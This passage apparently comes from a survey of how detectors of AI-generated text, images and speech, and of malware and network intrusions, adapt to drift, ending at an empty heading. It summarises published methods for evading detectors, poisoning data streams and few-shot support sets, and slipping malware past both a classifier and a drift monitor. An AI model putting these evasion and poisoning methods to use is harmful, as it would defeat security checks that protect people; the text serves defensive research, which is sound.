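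Pangram also classified whole abstracts, because it isn't meant for very short texts, while the adapted detector classified single sentences. A human-written abstract from 2020 has about seven sentences. If each had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, about half of all human-written abstracts would contain at least one flagged sentence. Requiring at least four flagged sentences to flag an abstract would cut that share to about 0.3%, but errors within one person's writing are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate would be higher.

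AI wrote 75% of the unlabelled sentences in the contest with the coding agent and 50% in the tests with new models. Ren and colleagues also varied the amounts of ordinary and rewritten AI text alongside 5,000 human sentences. Fairly small amounts were enough for the adapted detector to do much better than the ordinary one, but it can't learn the new style from a batch that contains no rewritten text.

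The formula also shows why very small amounts of rewritten text are a problem. If a batch of 10,000 sentences includes ten rewritten ones, catching all ten lowers the accepted share by only 0.1 percentage points. Rejecting ten unusual human sentences lowers it just as much, and a few thousand known human sentences can hardly reveal an error that rare. A company that screens millions of texts may receive enough output from each popular rewriting tool to adapt its detector this way. A teacher with 30 essays, two of them suspicious, can't, and neither can anyone who has to judge a single text.

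Adapting a detector to one new model also doesn't prepare it for the next, so the operator has to keep adapting it. When Ren and colleagues adapted ConDA, an earlier method, to unlabelled text from one model, it worked well on that model but poorly on models absent from both its labelled and unlabelled data. A faster variant makes repeated adaptation easier by updating the detector on a stream of as few as 64 sentences at a time. It trains on predicting hidden words in the incoming text, which needs no labels, and doesn't change the part that decides whether text is human or AI. It too performed well on rewritten text, although half of each batch was AI-written.

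### When the human writing changes

If human writing drifts, the term that the formula treats as fixed changes. The known human text no longer represents the new human text, so the classifier can lower its acceptances by rejecting human writing. Ren and colleagues tested five changes in the kind of writing on RAID, giving the method AI text of the new kind but human text only of the old kind. The adapted detector flagged 86% of human articles when the known human text was abstracts and the test was news. The rate was 87% in another case and about a third in the other three. The ordinary detector did worse, with rates between 76% and 90%. Like the failures on MAGE, these errors mainly affected people writing in unfamiliar genres.

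For gradual drift, Ren and colleagues reverse the roles by treating current AI text, which anyone can generate, as the known class and looking for human writing in the batch. They trained detectors as if no verified human text existed after 2010 and tested them on later abstracts. By 2020, the ordinary detector's false-positive rate had risen from 14.1% to 26.6%. The reversed method, given a fresh batch from each year, stayed at about 10%. A version that also used the labelled human text from 2010 rose from 8.9% to 14.1%, so the outdated labels seem to have hurt it somewhat. However, the reversed method missed more AI text than the ordinary detector.

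Much of this drift may be in subject matter. Ren and colleagues compared AI research abstracts from 2020 with sentences from 2025 that their detectors confidently classed as human. A simple model using 256 features of content distinguished the two years with an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.549 for one using 256 features of style. The 2025 sentences dealt with chatbots and AI agents, while the 2020 ones more often dealt with self-driving cars. The comparison excluded 2025 sentences that looked at all like AI, so it probably understates how much human style has changed. It still suggests that a detector trained on old human text can misclassify newer human text as AI because the topic is new.

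Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when human and AI writing change at the same time. When both change, neither class can serve as the fixed one, and the operator again needs at least a few verified, current human texts.

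## Adapting detectors of synthetic images and speech

Each image or voice generator leaves its own traces, so meta-learning can naturally treat each one as a separate task. Some image generators, for example, leave regular patterns in the fine detail when they enlarge a picture. Kukanov, Laakkonen and Hautamäki (2026) note in *How Meta-Learning Shapes LoRA Adapter Geometry in Speech Deepfake Detection* that each speech generator has its own acoustic artefacts, which the next one may not share.

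As with text, a defender who can run a new generator knows that everything it produces is synthetic. But commercial image services charge for pictures and restrict access, and a defender may have only a few recordings from a private voice-cloning tool. Defenders can often realistically collect ten examples, but not the tens of thousands that ordinary training uses.

### Prototypes for new image generators

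*Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies prototypical networks to this problem in its Few-Shot Detector. Each generator is treated as a separate class and all real photographs as one more, so training episodes can have more than two classes, although the detector in use only has to tell real from fake.

The study used GenImage, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs and 1.35 million generated images, and merged three generators that share the same structure, leaving six generator classes. Each test held out one generator and trained on the other five plus the photographs. Each training step drew three of these six classes at random, with five support and five query images from each. The network turned each image into 1,024 numbers and learned to match each query image to the prototype of its class. Half of the possible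 three-class combinations contain no photographs, so in those steps the network learned only to tell generators apart.

The detector adapts to the held-out generator by computing new prototypes from ten of that generator's images and ten photographs, without further training. The table gives its accuracy on each held-out generator and that of LaRE², the best of six earlier methods.

| Held-out generator | LaRE² | Few-Shot Detector, no new images | Few-Shot Detector, ten images |
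|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 62.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% |
| GLIDE | 80.2% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| ADM | 63.5% | 74.1% | 79.2% |
| Stable Diffusion | 79.6% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| VQDM | 76.9% | 69.1% | 76.2% |
| BigGAN | 72.0% | 62.1% | 82.2% |
| Average | 72.5% | 77.1% | 84.1% |

The reported gain of 11.6 points is the difference between 84.1% and 72.5%. The six earlier methods received no images from the held-out generator, and each of their classifiers had trained on only one generator, whereas the Few-Shot Detector trained on five. Without new images, it compares each input with prototypes from its training classes and still scores 77.1%. The ten images therefore account for about 7 of the 11.6 points, and the rest comes from the wider training data, the method or both. Wu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on the same five generators and fine-tuned on the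 same ten images, so the contribution of meta-training is unknown.

The new images helped most with BigGAN, the only one of the six generators that isn't a diffusion model. But a single new image can lower accuracy. On ADM, accuracy was 74.1% with no new images, 62.6% with one, 79.2% with ten and 81.7% with 200.

Moving a prototype to a new average can't separate classes that overlap in the embedding, as happened with the Vobfus malware and with images from the generator VQDM. Accuracy on VQDM's images was at least 96% when VQDM was among the training generators, but when it was held out, the network embedded many of them among the photographs.

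The test is also easier than real use, because the detector compares each image only with photographs and images from the one generator under test. An operator doesn't know where an image came from and would have to keep a prototype for every generator. With each extra prototype, a genuine photograph is more likely to lie closer to a fake class than to the class of real photographs.

### Fleet and newer generators

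Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, tested the Few-Shot Detector on their much more varied Treasure collection, which covers 64 generators, including 20 closed commercial ones such as Midjourney v7 and Nano Banana Pro. With ten images from each generator, the detector caught 99.7% of images from ProGAN, an early generator, but only 51.0% of those from FLUX.2. It also flagged 49.3% of human-made images in the FLUX.2 test, so its performance there was close to chance.

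The Fleet method starts from DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, and trains only small LoRA matrices inside it. Fleet projects the network's output into eight smaller representations, called subspaces. A second network receives only the fine detail of the image and assigns the subspaces weights that add up to 1. During initial training, a loss term penalises overlap between the average weights of AI images and those of human-made ones. Some subspaces then respond mainly to AI images and others mainly to human-made ones.

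A new generator may produce images that activate the wrong subspaces. Fleet corrects this by fine-tuning on the new examples with a penalty for each AI image $x$:

$$\alpha(x)\cdot\mu_{\text{human}}$$

Here $\alpha(x)$ is the list of weights for that image and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ is the average list for human-made images. Suppose there are two subspaces and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ is (0.9, 0.1). A new AI image with weights (0.7, 0.3) has a penalty of 0.66, and shifting its weights to (0.2, 0.8) lowers the penalty to 0.26. A corresponding term keeps human-made images away from the AI subspaces. Fleet also trains on 1,000 stored older images to avoid forgetting them, and it classifies by prototypes. It is a few-shot method, but it isn't meta-trained because it has no episodes with support and query sets.

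The next table gives averages over Treasure. PLM is the best of five detectors that don't adapt.

| Detector | AI images caught | Human-made images accepted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM, no new images | 76.6% | 99.8% | 88.2% |
| Few-Shot Detector, ten images | 68.3% | 83.5% | 75.9% |
| Fleet, ten images | 88.2% | 97.1% | 92.6% |

Fleet catches more AI images than PLM, but its false-positive rate is about 3%, compared with PLM's 0.2%. If 1% of images were AI-generated, about 79% of PLM's flags would be correct, compared with 23% of Fleet's. A stricter threshold might raise Fleet's share, since Fleet is better than PLM at ranking AI images above human-made ones.

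The comparison is probably unfair to the older Few-Shot Detector. Fleet's initial training used images from only two generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Few-Shot Detector scored almost perfectly on both, which suggests it was retrained on the same two. If so, it had only three classes, so every three-class episode would have used the same ones. It also uses a much smaller pretrained network than Fleet.

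A better test of Fleet's design is to compare it with plain fine-tuning of DINOv3, using LoRA and the same stored images. On eight selected generators, fine-tuning scored 91.35% and Fleet scored 93.26%. So the subspaces add about two points, and most of Fleet's advantage over the older method comes from other factors. The stored images matter more, since reducing them from 1,000 to 20 lowered the score by nearly 14 points. Adaptation therefore needs far more data than the ten new images.

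Fleet scored above 99.9% on a validation set with the same distribution as its initial training data. This is evidence that it retains what it learned before, but doesn't measure how well it adapts. On images from new generators, its detection rate ranged from 52.0% for Midjourney v7 to 100%. It caught 80.1% of Nano Banana Pro images but wrongly flagged 21% of human-made images.

On the same kind of validation set, which contains both AI-generated and human-made images, the Few-Shot Detector was 74.8% accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe this as severe forgetting. But the detector's weights don't change when it adapts, so the drop in accuracy presumably comes from replacing its old prototypes, which an operator could keep.

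### Updating one detector over 27 generators

Continual learning uses more examples of each generator and keeps one detector for all of them. In *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) arranged 27 generators by release date, from October 2017 to August 2024. They trained a detector on ProGAN, then updated it whenever its accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%. They made 13 updates, each using 100 to 1,000 images.

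An update trains on increasingly distorted copies of the new images, which makes overfitting less likely. It also penalises changes to weights that matter for older generators and replays up to 500 old images. At task number $t$, the method then moves the old weights only part of the way towards the new ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}}{t}$$

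At the fifth task, for example, the newly trained weights count for one fifth and the previous detector's weights for four fifths. This limits how much any single generator can change the detector.

After the last update, the method's average accuracy was about 92%. Retraining from scratch on all accumulated data gave 96%, and fine-tuning on each generator in turn gave 74%. A simpler method that replays a tenth of the older data reached 90.7%, so the more elaborate method mainly saves storage. Without weight averaging and replay, the more elaborate method's accuracy was 81.4%.

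These results don't show whether 500 images work better than ten, because the test images and pretrained networks differ from Fleet's. Fleet can also adapt repeatedly. In a sequence of five generators, its accuracy on images from GPT-4o was 88.1% just after adaptation and 91.0% after two further updates. An operator could adapt a detector with ten images in the first hours after a generator's release, then run a fuller update once more images have accumulated.

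### Compression, resizing and deliberate changes to images

Some apparent failures on new generators come from the images' file format. Wang, Lan and colleagues found that several detectors that look for low-level traces failed on four Stable Diffusion versions, whose images were JPEG files. The rest of the collection used PNG, which doesn't discard detail. One such detector, SAFE, was about 50% accurate on all four versions but 83–85% accurate on three newer generators whose images were in PNG format. The continual learner's average accuracy also fell most at the first JPEG update, from 96.2% to 87.4%.

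In the Fleet results, PLM similarly caught 99.0% of FLUX.1-dev images in an older collection, AIGIBench, but 0.1% of those in Treasure. For StyleGAN3, the figures were 95.5% and 0.0%. New generators can't explain these gaps, because each generator is nominally the same in both collections. Differences in compression, resizing or generation settings are more likely causes.

In tests of few-shot adaptation, the ten support images come from the same collection as the test images. A detector could therefore learn how that collection's files were processed, and then fail on the same generator's images after someone shares them on social media. Taking the support and test images from different collections would reveal this problem, but neither the Few-Shot Detector nor Fleet has been tested that way.

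Wang, Liu and colleagues applied blur and JPEG compression, with quality settings as low as 50. Fleet's accuracy was much more stable than its competitors', none of which had trained on such changes. Wang, Lan and colleagues applied blur and stronger compression, with settings as low as 30. Performance fell for all three detectors they compared, though least for their own. The main experiments on the Few-Shot Detector include neither compression nor blur.

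None of the three studies tested resizing on its own. The Few-Shot Detector resizes every image to 256 by 256 pixels before cropping, so its scores already include the effect of one resize. Fleet might be more sensitive to resizing because its choice of subspaces depends on fine detail that resizing alters.

None of these studies tested pixel changes computed to fool the adapted detector. Ordinary meta-learning gave no protection against such changes in tests by Goldblum and colleagues, so these detectors may well be vulnerable too.

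### Speech detectors with a few new recordings

Speech studies usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine speech. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

An early study, *Meta-Learning Approaches for Improving Detection of Unseen Speech Deepfakes* (Kukanov, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024), compared two meta-learning methods, ProtoNet and ProtoMAML. ProtoNet is a prototypical network. ProtoMAML sets the network's last layer from the prototypes and then improves the network by gradient descent, as MAML does.

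Both were trained on ASVspoof 2019, which contains genuine speech and six kinds of synthetic speech, in episodes of three classes with five recordings per class. Training updated only a small network on top of Wav2Vec 2.0, a large pretrained speech network. The table gives equal error rates after adaptation to 96 recordings per class from each test set, except for the two ordinary detectors, which were not adapted.

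| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 LA | ASVspoof 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | FakeAVCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all weights trained | 0.84% | 7.04% | 4.49% | 13.93% | 7.44% |
| Ordinary, Wav2Vec frozen | 1.46% | 11.39% | 8.35% | 21.67% | 6.07% |
| ProtoNet | 1.68% | 4.56% | 7.65% | 21.04% | 10.35% |
| ProtoMAML | 1.35% | 6.39% | 6.05% | 16.29% | 5.55% |

Most of the attacks in the ASVspoof 2019 test set were absent from training, yet every detector had an error rate below 2%. Error rose more when the detectors were tested on other datasets, especially In-the-Wild, which contains recordings of celebrities collected from the internet. Detection evidently depends on recording conditions as well as on the generator.

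The study's headline result is a fall in error rate on In-the-Wild from 21.67% to 10.42% with "just 96 samples", which means 96 per class, or 192 recordings in all. This result also took 5,000 gradient steps, compared with 25 for the results in the table, and Kukanov and colleagues tried different numbers of steps on In-the-Wild itself. The ordinary detector with all weights trained had already reached 13.93% without any new recordings, but they did not fine-tune it on the same 192. With only two recordings per class, both meta-learning methods did worse on In-the-Wild than the frozen detector without adaptation. Most of the improvement came by 16 recordings per class.

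### Speech detectors with no new recordings

Later speech work has mostly used meta-learning for domain generalisation, or MLDG, which needs no examples of the new attack. Each training step divides the known attacks into two groups. The model takes a gradient step on one group, and training then seeks weights that work well on that group before the step and on the other group after it:

$$\min_\theta \; F(\theta) + \beta\,G\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

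Here $F$ and $G$ are the losses on the two groups.

*Generalizable speech deepfake detection via meta-learned LoRA* (Laakkonen, Kukanov and Hautamäki, 2025) compared meta-learning domain generalization (MLDG) with ordinary training of the same LoRA matrices. With rank 4, MLDG reduced the average equal error rate over six test sets from 10.18% to 5.54%. With rank 16, it reduced the rate only from 8.29% to 7.74%.

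Random variation makes these gains hard to judge. Laakkonen and colleagues repeated ordinary training at rank 8 with five random seeds, and the average over five of the test sets ranged from 3.65% to 8.29%. The best of these runs did slightly better than the best MLDG model, which averages 3.97% on the same sets.

The advantage also shrinks when ordinary training gets the same data augmentation. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Qin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared MLDG with ordinary training on the same recordings, including copies with added noise and distortion. MLDG did worse in five of six comparisons across two networks and three test sets, though some differences were small.

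They trace the problem to conflicting gradients. In more than 43% of training steps, an update that helped one group of attacks worked against the other. If $g_F$ and $g_G$ are the two gradients and their dot product is negative, their method removes the conflicting part of $g_G$:

$$g_G \leftarrow g_G - \frac{g_G\cdot g_F}{\lVert g_F\rVert^2}\,g_F$$

For example, if $g_F$ is (1, 0) and $g_G$ is (−1, 2), their sum is (0, 2), which makes no progress on the first group. The correction changes $g_G$ to (0, 2), and the sum becomes (1, 2). Because gradients from small batches are noisy, a further version uses a running average of $g_F$ to detect and remove conflicts. These are the equal error rates for one of the two networks:

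| Training | ASVspoof 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 2.61% | 7.21% | 4.90% |
| MLDG | 2.74% | 7.33% | 5.81% |
| MLDG with averaged correction | 1.43% | 4.98% | 2.87% |

With the other network, the corrected version also beat ordinary training on all three sets, but by smaller margins. Meta-learning can therefore improve on ordinary training here, but its standard form does not do so reliably.

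Qin and colleagues also argue that similar attacks make poor training tasks. Accuracy on a separate test set was 67% when both groups of attacks came from one dataset and 95% when the second group came from a different dataset. The difference overstates the effect, because that second group consisted of three of the six attack types in the test set, none of which the first detector had trained on.

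More varied training data has not solved the problem either. The best variant trained on 22 attack types from three datasets had an error rate of 4.65% on In-the-Wild, but 20.28% and 23.79% on two other collections.

Compression has been studied more in speech than resizing has in images, since ASVspoof 2021 DF contains audio compressed in various ways. ProtoMAML's error rate on that set was 6.05%, but its support recordings came from the same set, so it could adapt to the compression too. Tests of deliberate perturbation are scarcer. ASVspoof 5 includes some adversarial attacks, and rank-4 MLDG had an error rate of 13.39% on it, about half that of ordinary training. However, Laakkonen and colleagues only report an error rate for the whole set, not for the adversarial attacks alone, and nobody in these studies designed a perturbation against the trained detector itself.

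## How drift and attacks combine

Most experiments test a detector on either drifted inputs or inputs that an attacker has altered. A deployed detector faces both, and each can make the other worse. Drift may make an old detector easier to fool, and the updates that correct for drift give attackers a new way to influence the detector.

### Whether an ageing detector is easier to fool

Drift could make a detector easier to attack even before it causes missed detections. Suppose a detector flags files that score above 0.5, and a malware family scores 0.9 in the detector's first year. If later versions of the family score 0.6, the detector still catches them, but an attacker has to lower the score by only 0.1 instead of 0.4 to evade it.

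*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tests this idea on Android programs from 2008 to 2020. One dataset covers 78,137 programs run on real phones, and another covers 63,991 run on an emulator (software that imitates a phone). Each record has static features, mainly the permissions a program requests, and dynamic features, which count the calls it makes to the operating system. The study evaluates seven kinds of classifier, from random forests to recurrent neural networks, on three schedules. The first trains and tests on the same year, the second trains on one year and tests on later years without an update, and the third retrains on all the data up to a given year and tests on later years.

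The simulated attacker has no access to these classifiers. It works out its changes on a simple substitute model and applies them to all seven. The main attack, FGSM, takes a single step in the direction that most increases the substitute's error. Adversarial accuracy is the share of altered inputs that a classifier still gets right, and the loss of robustness is

$$\text{RobustDrop} = \text{AA}_{\text{same year}} - \text{AA}_{\text{later year}}$$

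When the classifiers were not updated, this loss grew with the gap between training and testing. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if every longer gap brought a larger loss, was between 0.56 and 0.76. The published p-values fit a sample of 13 points, the number of possible gaps from 0 to 12 years. So the correlation seems to describe one summary value per gap, in which case it would not show how much individual classifiers varied.

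The loss also includes errors that need no attacker. The next table gives the results for classifiers without updates.

| Collection and features | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct decisions overturned | RobustDrop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, dynamic | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 18.0 |
| Emulator, static | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 |
| Real phones, dynamic | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 16.9 |
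| Real phones, static | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 |

With dynamic features, the attack overturned almost no correct decisions, so nearly all of the 17 to 18 points lost must have come from ordinary drift. With static features, the attack did a lot of damage, but usually no more to old classifiers than to fresh ones. The median ratio of its success rate on later years to its success rate on the training year was 1.02 on the emulator and 1.00 on real phones. Success did rise for some classifiers trained on the earliest years, and in several static tests accuracy fell faster under attack than without one. On the whole, ageing detectors made more errors under attack mainly because drift had already made them less accurate. Drift still helps attackers, who don't need to disguise malware that the detector already misses.

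With static features, retraining on all past data cut the loss from 10.5 to 3.6 points on the emulator and from 9.6 to 1.4 on real phones. Part of the benefit came from having more data, because a classifier retrained on a much smaller sample lost 6.8 and 3.6 points. With dynamic features, retraining increased the loss to 22.7 and 18.7 points. Accuracy without an attack also fell, so old system-call records may have misled the newer classifiers. Retraining also didn't make correct decisions harder to overturn. With static features, the attack's success rate rose to 25.6% on the emulator and 23.6% on real phones.

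Another attack, SPSA, had a success rate of zero in all four rows of the table, but this is weak evidence of resistance because rounding removed many of the attack's changes before they reached the classifiers. A program either requests a permission or doesn't, so the software had to round every altered static feature to 0 or 1. If an attack raises a 0 to 0.3, for example, rounding restores the 0. SPSA altered nine static features per program, and rounding removed every change, so the classifiers received the original programs. For dynamic features, rounding removed 97% of the changes on the emulator and 43% on real phones.

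Real attacks might succeed more or less often than the FGSM results suggest. The attack altered lists of features, but nobody built the corresponding programs, and some of them might not install or might no longer do any harm. An attacker who could query the real detector or change more features might succeed more often. Every experiment also used a single random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with another split of the data. Such variation can be large. Among the speech detectors of Laakkonen and colleagues, the worst of five seeds had more than twice the error rate of the best.

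### Whether adapting to drift protects against evasion

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a detector designed to follow drift. AdvDA isn't meta-learned, but it too has to adapt with limited labels. It converts each Windows program into an image and trains on labelled files from an old period and a few hundred from the latest month. Its loss has three terms:

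$$L_{\text{old}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2\,\Omega$$

The first two measure classification errors on old and new files. $\Omega$ is large when a second network, the discriminator, can classify files as old or new from the detector's internal features. Minimising it pushes the detector towards features that look the same in both periods. The "adversarial" in AdvDA's full name, adversarial domain adaptation, refers to the opposing objectives of the two networks, not to an attacker.

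The old files dated from March to May 2024. From July onwards, AdvDA adapted to 500 labelled files from one month and was tested on the next. Between 35% and 50% of the malware families in each test month had not appeared the month before.

Li and colleagues tried two attacks. The gradient-based attack has full access to the detector and slightly changes every pixel of the image, so the result may not correspond to a working program. The binary-level attack uses only the detector's score and alters the program file without changing what the program does. As a defence, they fine-tuned AdvDA on altered versions of its training files. The table averages the results over five months and three false-positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

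| Files altered for the defence | Small gradient attack succeeds | Larger gradient attack succeeds | Binary-level attack succeeds | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| New files, by gradient | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Old and new files, by gradient | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| New malware, at binary level | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
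| Old and new malware, at binary level | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The undefended detector failed against every gradient-based attack, so adapting to drift did not protect it from them. It did better against the binary-level attack, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues attribute AdvDA's resistance to its pretrained image network and to the features it learns while adapting, both of which may smooth over small local changes. But they didn't attack the same image network without drift adaptation, so it is unclear whether adaptation helped.

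Each defence worked only against the attack it had trained on. Even the 3.2% for the gradient defence applies only to changes of the size used in training, and larger changes defeated the same detector 75.9% of the time. Training on larger changes cut that figure to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware. The resistance of adversarial querying also depends on the attacker keeping to the changes expected in training.

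Altering old files was essential in the defence against the gradient attack, whose changes follow much the same pattern in any file. Binary-level changes are specific to each program, so altering old malware lowered the binary-level attack's success only from 5.1% to 3.2%. The altered files also replaced the unaltered old malware in the training set, and the detection rate fell to less than half. Generating the altered files took 17.66 of the 18.4 hours. Altering only the new malware is the better choice for an operator worried about binary-level evasion.

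The attack tests probably make all these detectors look more robust than they are. To compare them fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine versions in the study had already caught, which left 54 to 541 files per test. These were the files the detectors recognised most easily. AdvDA also missed about 30% of malware that nobody had altered to evade it.

Li and colleagues suggest running one detector for each kind of attack and flagging a file if any of them flags it, though they have not tested this. The false alarms would add up, so two detectors that each have a 1% false-positive rate would together flag up to 2% of harmless files.

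### False drift in the stream

Attackers can also target the detector's updates. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, by Korycki and Krawczyk, distinguishes two ways of poisoning a stream. Instance-based poisoning scatters individual corrupted examples through the stream. It rarely causes a false alarm but can slow or distort adaptation to real drift. Concept-based poisoning inserts groups of similar examples that look like a new distribution. A monitor may report this as drift, and the detector then adapts to the attacker's data.

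False drift can do harm even if every label is correct. If the detector sends unfamiliar inputs to an analyst, the attacker's examples use up part of the labelling budget, leaving fewer labels for real changes.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested five existing monitors on 12 streams, including two of network attacks. They either gave 5% to 25% of the examples random wrong labels or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. Every stream had at least a million examples, so even 100 false concepts made up at most 2.5% of a stream. Yet the classifiers that relied on these monitors eventually did worse than random guessing.

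Their own monitor is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and reports drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes. Two additions protect it from poisoned data by limiting how much extreme examples can influence an update and switching off input features that appear corrupted. The protected monitor ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of poisoning. Limiting the influence of extreme examples helped more against scattered errors, while switching off features helped more against false concepts. The rankings are more reliable than the sizes of these gains, which are hard to interpret because the paper defines its main measure as a loss but treats higher values as better.

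The wrong labels were random and the false concepts came from standard data generators, so neither kind of poisoning was designed to defeat this monitor. The approach also assumes that real drift grows over time while an attack remains a small or occasional part of the stream. But new malware families start small too. FARM, for example, forms a new prototype from only ten similar files, so a monitor that ignored every small group would delay the adaptation FARM is meant to provide.

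Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, made an earlier attempt at robust drift detection in security. Despite its title, the method has no support or query sets and isn't meta-learned in that sense. It trains an encoder to place examples of the same class close together, represents each class by a prototype, and treats an input far from every prototype as drifted. The distance combines two measures:

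$$D = d_R + \lambda_1 d_E$$

Here $d_E$ is the ordinary distance between an input and a prototype, and $d_R$ is a geometric measure meant to reflect the shape of the whole class. The idea is that an attacker may move a single example close to a prototype without making it fit the class as a whole. When enough drifted examples accumulate, they form a new prototype.

To simulate drift, Kuppa and Le-Khac left whole classes out of training. With two classes missing from network traffic, their method identified the unfamiliar examples with an F1 of 0.942, compared with 0.897 for CADE, a widely used monitor. With four missing, the scores were 0.813 and 0.704. They report that their method's performance stayed stable when 20% of the test examples in each class came from an attacker, while the other methods deteriorated sharply. But they assume the attacker doesn't know the defence. The experiments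 don't cover an attacker who knows how the distance works and could look for changes that keep both parts of it small.

### Poisoned support sets

Few-shot adaptation gives each example a lot of influence. In a prototypical network with $k$ support examples per class, replacing one example with another at distance $\Delta$ moves that class's prototype by $\Delta/k$. Each example makes up 20% of the average when there are five shots, compared with 0.2% when there are 500.

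A detector might have three harmless support files with embeddings 1, 2 and 3, and a malicious prototype at 7. The harmless prototype is 2, and the dividing line is at 4.5. If an attacker replaces the support file at 3 with a harmless but unusual program at 6, the harmless prototype moves to 3 and the line to 5. The detector then classifies malware at 4.8 as harmless. The attacker's program is correctly labelled, so checking labels would not prevent this.

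Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, studied this kind of attack on image classifiers. The attacker leaves the labels alone and looks for small changes $\delta$ to the support images that do the most damage after adaptation:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\epsilon} L_Q\big(A(\theta,\,S+\delta)\big)$$

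Here $A(\theta, S+\delta)$ stands for the weights after adapting on the altered support set, and $L_Q$ is the loss on unaltered query images. Adversarial querying deals with the opposite case, an attack on the query images.

The main target combined generated weights with prototypes. Hard-to-notice changes to 20% of the support images cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.6% to 13.5%. The attack also worked on query images that the attacker had not used to prepare it. Attacks on MAML and on plain prototypical networks had similar results.

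This attacker had full access to the model, and the attack was much weaker without that access. In one test, the attacker altered a fifth of the support images using one network and used them against another with a different feature extractor, and accuracy fell only from 55.1% to 51.7%. Ordinary adversarial examples, each made separately and placed in the support set, lowered it to 48.4%. Several attempts to make the coordinated attack transfer better gave it no significant advantage over these.

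Keeping the adapted model private therefore seems to offer some protection, though a detector that uses a well-known public network for its features may reveal part of it. The attack also lowered accuracy in general, which an operator would soon notice. A malware author would prefer a detector that works normally except on the author's own files, but Oldewage and colleagues did not test an attack with that aim. They also did not test meta-training on altered support images and clean query images, which would be a natural defence because it trains a model to adapt well from poisoned data.

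### Misleading the classifier and the monitor together

Yang and colleagues studied malware that has to get past two checks. A classifier must label it harmless, and a drift monitor must not rank it among the 500 most unusual files of the month, because an analyst inspects those by hand. In their Windows data, the 500 files were about 8% of the month's total. The attacker had a tenth of the original training files and used them to build substitute models.

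Larger changes generally work better against the classifier alone. Success against the classifier and CADE together first rose and then fell as the changes grew. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class, and heavily altered malware was classified as harmless but lay far from every centre. Transcendent, another monitor, was easier to evade with large changes. In this study it measured how typical a file was by its distance from the boundary between the classes, so an altered file could move deep into the harmless side and be rated as typical.

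The attacker could also poison the next update with harmless programs that were again correctly labelled but carried a hidden pattern. The aim was to make the retrained classifier associate the pattern with harmless software, so that malware with the same pattern would pass. Against CADE, more poison sometimes lowered the attack's overall success rate. CADE has to reconstruct each file from a short list of numbers, and many slightly different poisoned files need room in the space those numbers define. Yang and colleagues argue that CADE therefore moved the poisoned files away from the centre of the harmless class, which made them look unusual again.

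A monitor can thus protect the classifier from malware that would otherwise fool it. But this protection depends on the monitor's design, and in these experiments it worked best against attackers who changed or poisoned too much. An attacker who changes or poisons the right amount can still get past both the monitor and the classifier.

### Opponents who return after every update

In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Rivas and Piplai (2026) set up a contest with several rounds. Four simulated attackers learned to alter malicious network packets and were rewarded both for evading the detector and for using a different strategy from the others. After each attack, the defender chose one of four ways to update the detector. The table shows the detector's accuracy when the four attackers took turns.

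| Attacker | Before the attack | Under attack | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 34.8% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 7.4% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 4.3% | 92.4% |

Retraining restored most of the detector's accuracy each time, but the next attacker broke the detector again. High accuracy after an update was therefore a poor predictor of accuracy against the next attacker.

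Rivas and Piplai attribute the repeated failures to the variety of attack strategies, but another of their experiments casts doubt on that. When they used the first attacker for three rounds in a row, accuracy under attack was 88.8%, 31.5% and 4.8%, almost the same as with three different attackers. An attacker that relearns after each update may be enough to cause the failures, whether or not its strategy is new. Oddly, the original detector also withstood its first attack far better than the retrained versions withstood theirs. Perhaps retraining made the detector rely on features that were easier to manipulate, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

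The attackers could also shift a packet's numerical features by up to 0.25 in either direction, with no check that the altered packet would still work. But even with a limit of 0.01, accuracy fell to 30.6% in the second round and 7.4% in the third.

### Safeguards for updates

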